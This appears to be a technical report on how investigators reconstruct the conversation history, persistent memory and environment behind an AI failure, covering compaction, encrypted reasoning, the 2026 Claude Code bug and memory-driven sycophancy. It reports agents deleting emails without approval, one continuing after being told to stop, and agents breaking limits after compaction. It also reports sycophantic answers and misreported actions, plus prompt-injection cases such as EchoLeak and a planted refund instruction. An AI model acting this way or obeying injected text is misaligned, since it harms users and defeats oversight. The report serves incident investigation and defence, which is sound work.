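# Reconstructing the conversation history, memory and environment behind an AI failure

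## What an AI system's output depends on

When an AI system gives a harmful answer or takes a harmful action, the company that runs it, a regulator, a court, or the person harmed may later have to work out why. Many such systems now run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. The model keeps nothing between responses. When it seems to remember a user, other software has stored something about that user and fed it back in. The cause of a bad answer can therefore be a chat from months ago, a note that the software kept, or a web page that its owner has since changed. Reconstructing the failure means recovering these as they stood at the time.

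### How one response comes about

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where an agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response: instructions, conversation history, memory notes, retrieved documents and tool results. The harness also controls which tools the model may call, where state is stored, how the system recovers from failures and when it stops, according to the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026).

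Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through these steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before that request reaches the model, the harness and OpenAI's server put up to seven other items ahead of it, which the user may never have looked at. These are a system message whose content the server controls, a list of tool definitions, the instructions for the model, a description of what the agent may do to files and the network, two optional sets of standing instructions from the user's configuration and other sources, and a note of the working directory.

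The server then turns the list into tokens, short pieces of text coded as numbers, and the model produces its output one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The output is either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the result to the list, and sends the whole list back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. By then the agent may have changed the environment state: the files, databases, running programs, accounts and remote services that it reads or writes.

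The list cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the largest amount of text, in tokens, that it can take at once. When a conversation nears the limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise the message history, then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The guide also covers notes that an agent writes outside the window and reads back later. Notes that outlast the conversation and enter the context of later ones form a persistent memory.

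### Notation for a run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a starting state, a series of actions that each bring back an observation, and a final outcome. In symbols:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n, o_n, y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the exact state from which the agent decides at step $k$. It contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool schemas (descriptions of each tool and how to call it) and the full message history, and any memory notes, documents or earlier tool results that the harness has inserted belong to it too. In other words, $s_k$ is the context. The action $a_k$ is what the model produces, a message or a tool call. The observation $o_k$ is what the tool or web page returned. The outcome $y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for the whole run, which comes from a rule that the investigator supplies. Each action is a random draw:

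$$a_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$$

The policy $\pi$ represents the model version and its sampling settings. It assigns a probability to every possible action given $s_k$, so two runs from the same context can produce different actions. Hosted models vary somewhat even at temperature 0, which should make them pick the most likely token every time.

Notation differs between papers, which can be confusing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses $h_t$ for the history the agent sees and reserves $s_t$ for the environment state. It adds a process state $p_t$, which includes open file handles and the position of random number streams. Shah's usage is more convenient for asking what the model received.

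In the simplest harness, the next context is the old one with two things added at the end:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + a_k + o_k$$

where the plus sign means appending text. Codex mostly works this way. Bolin points out that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, because this lets the server reuse earlier computation. It is also convenient for an investigator: anyone who has the last context of a run can cut it back and obtain every earlier one. Compaction ruins this, since nobody can work backwards from a summary to the text it replaced. And some of what survives is unreadable. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that it produces before an answer or action, comes back to Codex as a short summary plus an encrypted block for OpenAI's server to decrypt. The user's machine holds that block and sends it back with the next request, but the user cannot read it.

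### A constructed example

In this invented case, a user tells a chat assistant in March that she takes 5 mg of a certain medicine once a week. The assistant stores the note "takes 5 mg of the medicine", leaving out "once a week". In June she opens a new conversation and asks how much she should take. The harness puts the March note into the context, and the model calls a web tool, which returns a pharmacy page with a dosing table for a different illness, for which patients take the medicine daily. The assistant tells her to take 5 mg every day. She does, and falls ill. In July she mentions the weekly schedule again, and the assistant rewrites its note to include it. The pharmacy corrects its page in August, and she complains in September.

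In the notation above, $s_1$ contains the system prompt, the tool schemas, the March note and the June question. The action $a_1$ is the request for the page, $o_1$ is the page as it was in June, $s_2$ combines $s_1$, $a_1$ and $o_1$, and $a_2$ is the harmful answer. The harm that makes $y$ a bad outcome happened in her kitchen, where there are no logs.

An investigator who opens the account in September finds incomplete evidence that implicates the wrong party. The visible chat shows a question and a wrong answer, and contains one item of $s_1$. If it also shows a link to the pharmacy, the link leads to the corrected page. The memory settings display the corrected note. The model therefore appears to have had two good sources and used neither, which makes the model developer appear to be at fault.

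### The components and who holds them

The table lists the components of a response and where each enters the notation. In the third column, "transcript" means the stored record of one run: messages, tool calls, tool results and any saved chain of thought.

| Component | Where it enters | Who holds it | What can overwrite or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | $\pi$ | The developer | An update under the same product name |
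| System prompt | $s_k$ | The company that runs the interface | An edit by that company |
| Conversation history | $s_k$ | A company's server or the user's machine | Compaction, deletion by the user, the end of a retention period |
| Persistent memory | $s_k$ | A company's server or files on the user's machine | The agent's own later notes, edits by the user |
| Retrieved text | $s_k$, often by way of $o_k$ | The owner of the site or database; the transcript, if the harness kept a copy | An edit by the owner |
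| Tool results | $o_k$, then $s_{k+1}$ | The harness's logs, sometimes the tool's operator | Clearing of old results from the context, deletion of logs |
| Environment state | $o_k$ | The user, the deployer, outside services | The agent's own actions and everybody else's |
| Sampling | $\pi$ | The harness holds the settings; often nobody holds the random draw | New settings; a new draw on every run |

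The factors in the first two rows have each caused a well-known failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes both. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have caused this in combination. In May 2025, someone modified the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Even a complete transcript saved by a user would not have included the system prompt text that caused this.

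Tool results can also be missing from a context because some harnesses hand part of the work to a sub-agent, a second model call with its own context. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If the medicine assistant had worked this way, the model that wrote the answer might have received only the sub-agent's summary of the pharmacy page, and the investigator would need both contexts.

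### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the necessary information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model and the harness (which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding). The logs include system and user prompts, outside text such as web pages, chain of thought, responses and actions, with timestamps and identifiers to link them. In the medicine case, they would contain the June context, with the note and the page as the model received them. Chain of thought would also help, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning that led to the answer.

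The second category covers the system behind the conversation, including the exact model version, settings such as temperature and random seed, and change logs for the model and the scaffolding. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the model itself, in the same version and runtime environment as in the incident. A change log could matter a good deal here because a recent revision of the memory feature might explain why the March note lost its last three words.

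Some of the information an investigator needs about tools is held outside the AI company. The investigator needs to know which tool and version the agent used, what the tool could do, how the agent got access, which errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the interaction. Ezell and colleagues give the contents of a shopping cart as an example of such state. Only the user can supply some details, such as the permissions she granted, her cookie settings or the Python libraries on her machine. For a tool's public documentation, Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies from the time of the incident. Archived copies would be useful for pharmacy pages too.

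Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. The public advisories explain that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data. They don't explain whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or recognised them and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces to determine which happened.

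The framework has less detail on memory, where it is most needed for the medicine case. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on attacks against agents that draws on 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) add a record of every memory read and write. They consider a version number enough for a source that the agent cannot alter, but memory that the agent can write to must be stored in full. Under that rule, the July rewrite would appear as a dated entry, with the March text still on file. They also warn that manipulated context may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident.

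Investigators may be unable to get much of this information today. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that deployers may be unable to monitor the context that users supply, and that existing agent memory systems may not support an investigation. Automated monitors may also miss a failure when it happens, so the records have to be kept before anyone knows that they matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

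### What happened, what the model received, and what caused the outcome

Even a complete log leaves part of the inquiry open, because three different questions are in play and each needs its own evidence.

What happened in a run consists of the agent's actions and their effects. The agent's own account is weak evidence of these, since an agent can report a refund that never went through. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for testing how well failures can be diagnosed, scores a run by its effects. A checker compares the final environment state with the effects the task should have had and sets the score $y$ to 0 or 1 accordingly.

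At each step, the model received the content of $s_k$. In the medicine case, this was the note and the page as they stood in June, which only a record from June can establish. If someone asks the assistant the same question in September, it receives a different note and a different page. Even with the task unchanged, a rerun can turn out differently. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Repair or Resample?* that complete reruns reproduced the original failure in only 67.97% of executions.

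The hardest question is what caused the outcome. Suppose the investigator recovers $s_2$ in full. The note lacks "once a week" and the page covers the wrong illness. Either defect might have been enough, the harm might have needed both, or the model might have given the same answer from a correct note and a correct page. Reading $s_2$ more closely will not show which is true. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more generally that a label assigned from a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They mention MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. It includes poor verification, yet its creators report that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

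The cause of a failure can also lie in an earlier step than the one that does the damage. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the harm, but it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier, and a fix aimed at the call would leave that decision unchanged.

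Shah, like Pakhomov and Nijkamp, would settle such cases by experiment. The investigator returns to a recorded point, changes one thing, lets the agent continue, and sees whether the outcome changes. In the medicine case, one test would restore "once a week" to the note and leave the page, the system prompt and the question unchanged. A second would restore only the page. An investigator who has only the September note and the September page cannot set up either test.

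## Conversation history: what the user saw and what the model was given

A user can scroll back through every message in a long chat, but the model that wrote the latest reply may have received only a fraction of them. In a short conversation, what the user saw and what the model received mostly match, apart from the system prompt and other items that the harness adds, such as notes from other conversations. Once the conversation outgrows the context window, some of it has to be left out, and the chat on the screen usually doesn't show which parts.

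### How harnesses shorten a conversation

The simplest method is truncation, which drops the oldest messages and keeps the latest ones that fit. It needs no model call and leaves the remaining messages unchanged. But it drops the opening message first, where many users put their instructions. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed an instruction in the first turn of conversations of about 100,000 tokens and kept only the five most recent turns, almost none of the instructions survived.

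Compaction replaces older text with a summary, usually when the context window is 90–95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives the default summary prompt for a version of compaction that runs in the deployer's own software. The prompt asks for the user's request and any constraints, the current state of the work, discoveries, next steps, and anything else to preserve, including promises made to the user. In the guide's example, about 100,000 tokens shrink to 2,000 or 3,000. A deployer can also summarise only the older turns and keep recent ones word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, so an investigator who knows that compaction took place still has to find out where the summary ended and the original text began.

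A third method removes only one kind of content. Anthropic's API, the interface through which deployers send requests to its models, can clear old tool results. By default, it starts clearing when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent results and replaces the others with placeholder text. The tool calls stay, so the prompt still shows that the model opened a file but not what the file contained. Anthropic reported that this feature, called context editing, alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and that it cut token use by 84% in a test with 100 turns of web search.

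Much of this editing happens on the provider's servers, after the deployer sends the request. When Anthropic's API clears tool results, the deployer's software keeps the full history. The database of Agno, a framework for building agents, also stores its session history unaffected by those edits. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a similar arrangement for summaries, in which the deployer keeps appending to its list and the API drops everything before the summary. In these cases, a log of what the deployer sent will contain more than the model received. With OpenAI's API, the log can also contain much less, because a deployer can send an identifier for the previous response plus the new user message, and OpenAI supplies the earlier conversation from its own storage.

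### A 900,000-token conversation in a 200,000-token window

In this invented case, a developer works with a coding agent in one conversation until it reaches 900,000 tokens. The size is not far-fetched: InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who described a user with 900,000 tokens in context as an extreme case. The model here has a window of 200,000 tokens, so the share of the conversation that it can receive word for word is at most

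$$\frac{200{,}000}{900{,}000} \approx 22\%$$

The real share is lower. If the system prompt and tool definitions take up 15,000 tokens and the harness keeps 20,000 free for the reply, 165,000 tokens remain, or 18%.

The developer told the agent in her first message never to touch the production database. At the end of the conversation, the agent deleted a table from it. Whether the agent still had her instruction by then depends on how the harness shortened the history.

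| Method | Word for word in the final context | Share of the conversation | The instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Tokens 735,001 to 900,000 | 18% | Absent |
| Compaction of the whole history at 180,000 tokens, into a summary of 5,000 | Tokens 805,001 to 900,000 | 11% | Present only if five summaries in a row kept it |
| Clearing of all but the last three tool results | 150,000 tokens of messages and tool calls, 10,000 of tool results | 18% | Present |

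In the compaction row, the context first reaches 180,000 tokens when the conversation is 165,000 tokens long. The summary then occupies 5,000 tokens, so each later compaction comes after another 160,000 tokens, at 325,000, 485,000, 645,000 and 805,000. The harness makes each summary from the previous summary and the text added since then. The last row assumes that tool results made up 750,000 of the 900,000 tokens and ignores the small placeholders.

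The saved chat is identical in all three cases. If the harness cleared tool results, the model had the rule and broke it. If the harness truncated the conversation, the model never received the rule in that request, and the fault is in the harness or in the decision to use it for such a long job. If the harness compacted the conversation, investigators can't tell whether the model had the rule without the text of the fifth summary. The boundaries also matter for later messages. An instruction at token 780,000 would be in the context word for word under truncation, but under compaction it would survive only if the summary mentioned it. Investigators can work out from the window size that at most 22% of the conversation fit in the context, but not which parts were included.

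### Reasoning that the deployer cannot read

Even a deployer that stores every byte cannot read some of what the model receives, such as the encrypted reasoning that Codex sends back and forth. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* shows that when OpenAI stores the conversation, the deployer can pass back an identifier instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, recommends returning all the reasoning items during a series of tool calls. OpenAI's servers ignore the items that are not relevant, so the deployer cannot tell which of the items it sent were used by the model.

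Anthropic has a comparable system. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Deployers can get a summary written by a different model, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 omit it by default. The full reasoning is passed in an encrypted field. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in the context, while Claude Haiku 4.5 keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. Switching models can also remove earlier reasoning. For example, if a user switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops the earlier reasoning because Opus 5.5 cannot read Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks. The API returns no error, and the visible messages stay the same.

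Summaries can also be unreadable. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that the company describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Deployers may then drop the items that came before it to keep requests small. If a deployer also deletes those items from its own records, it has no readable account of the early conversation. Even a deployer that keeps the items cannot check whether the summary included a particular instruction.

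### The Claude Code fault of March and April 2026

In spring 2026, a mistake in this system affected Claude Code users for about two weeks. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives Anthropic's account.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so on each turn the model has its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic's servers also cache recently used prompts, which makes the next request cheaper. After a period of inactivity, the cache discards the prompt, and a returning user has to pay to process the whole history again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the old reasoning once, then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

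A bug cleared the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving it with only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so even the reasoning from the current piece of work disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also hit their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug, since requests with missing blocks no longer matched the cache.

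The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One was a server-side experiment with message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the builds that customers had. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. It credits users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

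Some people routinely work in stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 idle sessions on his machine, after closing dozens more a few days earlier. He estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

Other changes overlapped with this one. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed that on 7 April. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, then removed it on 20 April after a test showed a 3% drop in quality. Someone investigating a bad edit from 5 April would therefore need to know the effort setting, the build, and whether the session had ever been idle for an hour, none of which is in the chat messages.

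InfoQ describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although the company's account does not confirm all her claims. The stored sessions showed that behaviour had changed, but Anthropic found the reason in the code that built the requests.

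It is harder to say how much the missing reasoning mattered in a given session. Salle and colleagues tested something similar by deleting earlier reasoning before each compaction. On PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate a research paper, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The score of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that the Claude Code bug affected, did not fall. Their test removed reasoning far less often than the bug did, so the result doesn't contradict the users. It is consistent with Anthropic's admission that its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

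During those weeks, the model received incomplete requests in sessions that had been idle, although the saved chats are complete. A person who opens one of these chats may find every message, tool call and result in order, and wrongly conclude that the model had all of it, plus its own reasoning, and acted carelessly.

### An instruction lost in an inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails without her approval. In her post, reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. *Fortune* also reported the incident in *AI agents that do your work while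 you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

Her explanation is plausible, but it rests on her own account. She had also deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand and thought she might have missed some, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She called that "the part I haven't figured out yet". Her screenshot also shows the agent carrying on after she had written "Stop don't do anything", which the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain. Perhaps the harness had not yet passed her messages on to the model. Published accounts also differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says it reportedly tried to delete emails. The summary and the requests that followed it would resolve most of these questions.

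Wang and colleagues built an experiment around the incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five wordings of that message. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

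The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that had lost it. The rates of unauthorised deletion were therefore

$$\frac{28}{75} \approx 37\% \text{ without the instruction}, \qquad \frac{2}{25} = 8\% \text{ with it}$$

These numbers are small, and sessions that share a seed may not be independent. Still, the comparison suggests that losing the instruction made a deletion much more likely. It didn't make one certain, since 47 sessions lost the instruction and deleted nothing. A summary that dropped a rule is therefore good evidence of what the model received, but it doesn't prove that the omission caused the failure. Wang and colleagues also restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

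### What summaries tend to drop

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different constraints into 50 long contexts from each of three sources: ordinary chats, agent sessions with tools, and long research tasks. The methods they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average, though GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. On the agent sessions, retention reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long, and fell as the history grew. Some of the contexts were unrelated conversations stitched together, which could make a stray instruction look less important. But when the researchers paired real instructions from GitHub issues with the coding sessions that had resolved those issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions.

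Salle and colleagues used stronger models and realistic jobs. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and do not derive the new program from the old one. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two after the tenth compaction. If every compaction lost a third of the remaining rules, only $(2/3)^{10} \approx 2\%$ of them would be left after ten, but about a third were. A rule that makes it into the first summary seems more likely to last, so the first summary is particularly useful to store. The test covers only two programs, and another model judged whether each rule was present.

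Meanwhile, task scores barely changed for the models with million-token windows, whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files but can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation once the summary omits it. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent's work after compaction may therefore look competent to an investigator right up to the forbidden act.

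In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), compaction led the agent to break the limits on what it could do only when the summary omitted those limits. The violation rate was 87% in that case, and zero when the summary preserved the limits or the agent had the full context.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied agents that could look up earlier facts again after compaction, and argues that missing information only partly explains why they did worse. To isolate the effect of a summary, the experimenters kept the task and the decision point fixed, replaced the full history with different shortened versions, and sampled 24 next actions for each version. An investigator who has both the summary and the original messages could do the same for a single incident.

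### When the model still has everything

Models can also fail in long conversations when no text is missing. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models with users who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The models mostly responded safely on the first turn, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised in medicine dropped below 4.0 by the third turn.

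Three turns is a short conversation, and in both tests someone was trying to get a harmful answer, so the decline could come more from persistence and small concessions than from the amount of text. Either way, an investigator who sends the model only the final question may get a safe answer and learn little about how the model responded to that question after the earlier conversation.

This leaves two explanations for an agent that stops following an early instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes instructions that compaction has deleted from instructions that are still in the context but lose their influence as the conversation gets deeper. It credits the second finding to a separate study by Gamage, who attributes it to the model's attention being spread over more text. The two look alike to the user but need different repairs. Deletion calls for a better way of preserving instructions,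 while loss of influence calls for a better model or shorter sessions. An investigator can tell them apart only by checking the context from the time of the failure.

### What to store for each request

The safest record is the exact text that went to the model, saved for every request. It is bulky. If the coding agent in the 900,000-token example adds 2,000 tokens with each request, it makes 450 requests, and under the compaction scheme their contexts average about 100,000 tokens. That comes to 45 million tokens, fifty times the length of the conversation. The alternative is a recipe that rebuilds each context from parts stored once. It would need:

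- every message, tool call and tool result in full, in order, including those that the harness later removed from the context
- for each request, which of these went in, and the text of any summary that replaced the others
- the system prompt and tool definitions in force at the time
- the harness version, with any experiments switched on for that user
- the model version and settings, including reasoning effort and the thresholds for clearing and compaction
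- whatever the provider returned, including identifiers, encrypted items and reports of its own edits

The summaries have to be stored as text because a model generates them, and running the compaction again would produce a new summary, which might keep a rule that the original lost. The experiments belong on the list because two of them changed whether the bug appeared in Claude Code.

The provider can report some of what happens on its servers. Anthropic's API lists the edits it applied, with the number of tool results it cleared and the number of tokens this removed. The list does not identify the cleared results, but the API clears the oldest first, so someone with the full history and the settings can usually work out which ones they were. To check a rebuilt context, the deployer could store a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) of each request when sending it. The hash covers only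 what the deployer sent. Anthropic's token counter gives a weaker check on server edits, since it returns the length of a prompt after clearing.

Encrypted reasoning is worth keeping even though the deployer cannot read it, because a faithful rerun needs it. However, reasoning blocks from some recent Claude models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked account. On several of these models, the API also checks whether the text before each block has changed. If an investigator corrects one line of the system prompt and resends the rest, the later blocks fail the check, and the API either rejects the request or, if the deployer has opted in, drops those blocks. If it drops them, the rerun changes both the system prompt and the reasoning the model is given.

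## Persistent memory and personalization

A model may receive notes from persistent memory along with the conversation, so an investigator who has every request in the conversation may still not know where the failure began. The software that writes these notes can drop or distort details from the conversations they are based on. The investigator needs the memory as it stood when the model answered, which often differs from what the user can see today.

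### From a remark to a line in the context

In the medicine case, the user mentioned her weekly dose in March and got the harmful answer in June. Between the two, a typical memory system goes through four steps.

Persistent memory starts with extraction, in which a model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping, which can be very little. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can attach to a model. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, from conversations about moral questions in which the user and the assistant each spoke up to four times.

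The system then reconciles the new notes with the old ones. It may add a new note, merge it with an old one, or overwrite the old one. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several designs. Some only append notes, while others, such as Mastra, overwrite them and keep no link to the source. In the medicine case, the system overwrote the March note in July, and its contents were lost.

When the user asks something new, the system retrieves notes for it. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, Mem0 returned every note it held for the user, while MemOS and Zep searched for relevant ones. A common kind of search uses an embedding, a function $e$ that turns a text into a list of numbers, and keeps the notes whose numbers point in nearly the same direction as those of the question $q$:

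$$R = \{\, m \in M : \cos(e(m), e(q)) > \tau \,\}$$

Here $M$ is the set of stored notes, $R$ is the set that the search returns, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the system's designers choose. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that this choice greatly affects models' answers. When models received all the notes, notes about one part of a user's life wrongly affected answers about another in 56.2% of the relevant tests. With a threshold of 0.50, this fell to 24.4%, but the share of tests in which the model failed to use a helpful note properly rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

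Finally, the harness formats the notes and puts them into the context, often as a plain list. Hannoon and colleagues also tested the same models with the same notes sorted under headings such as health and finance. Sorting lowered the rate of wrongful influence from 69% to 55% for DeepSeek V3.2, and by an average of 8.8 points across seven models. The same model can therefore answer differently in two harnesses with identical notes.

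### What the main assistants disclose

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* (late 2026 version), Claude saves notes by topic while the user is chatting. Users can read, edit and delete each topic, and data exports include all of them. By default Claude doesn't save health information or other sensitive subjects, so it would not have kept the medicine note unless the user had opted in. Paying users can also have Claude search their past chats. These searches appear in the conversation as tool calls, with links an investigator can follow to the original chats.

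ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has also curated memories from the user's chat history. Users can read and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details.

A list of sources may also appear below an answer. It began to include past chats in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. The list may not include every factor that shaped the answer. It also disappears when someone shares the conversation through a link, so an investigator who receives a shared link doesn't get the only visible sign of which memories were involved.

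ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word its web searches. In the medicine case, the March note could therefore cause harm by affecting which page came back as $o_1$, how the model read it, or both.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that, besides chats, Gemini can also use a person's web search history and the Meta AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram. The paper adds that it remains unclear how commercial assistants extract details from conversations and present them to the model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages explain the settings but don't give the extraction prompts or the rules for ranking notes.

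### How much memory changes answers

Most of the available measurements concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or candour.

Jain and colleagues collected real conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. On average, each student made 90 queries and produced a conversation of about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the user's part. Each model answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that conversation.

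For three of the models, the profile increased sycophancy much more than the conversation it came from. The profile raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without context), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while the whole conversation raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout changed only with the conversation.

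The facts in the profiles may not have caused the increase. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for some of it. Unrelated conversations with no personal details also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also used their own memory setup, because the companies do not offer their memory features through the API.

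Bensal and colleagues did test commercial memory systems, though with invented users. One model played a user with a mistaken belief, another played an assistant that kindly corrected it, and the researchers fed the conversation to each memory system. They then asked a multiple-choice question to which the belief suggested a wrong answer. Their main measure is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without any context but changed to the user's wrong option afterwards:

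$$P(y_i = y_i^* \mid y_i^0 = \hat{y}_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i^*$ the wrong option that the belief favours, $y_i^0$ the answer without context and $\hat{y}_i$ the correct answer. On 200 moral dilemmas, the rates were as follows.

| Model | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
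| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

On science and medicine the effect was much smaller. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 1.5% with the chat history to 4.3% with Mem0.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tends to store the user's belief and discard the assistant's correction. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate on the moral dilemmas was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had firmly disagreed, so the notes seem to have recorded almost none of the disagreement. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Replacing Mem0's notes with a similarly compressed prose summary of both sides reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

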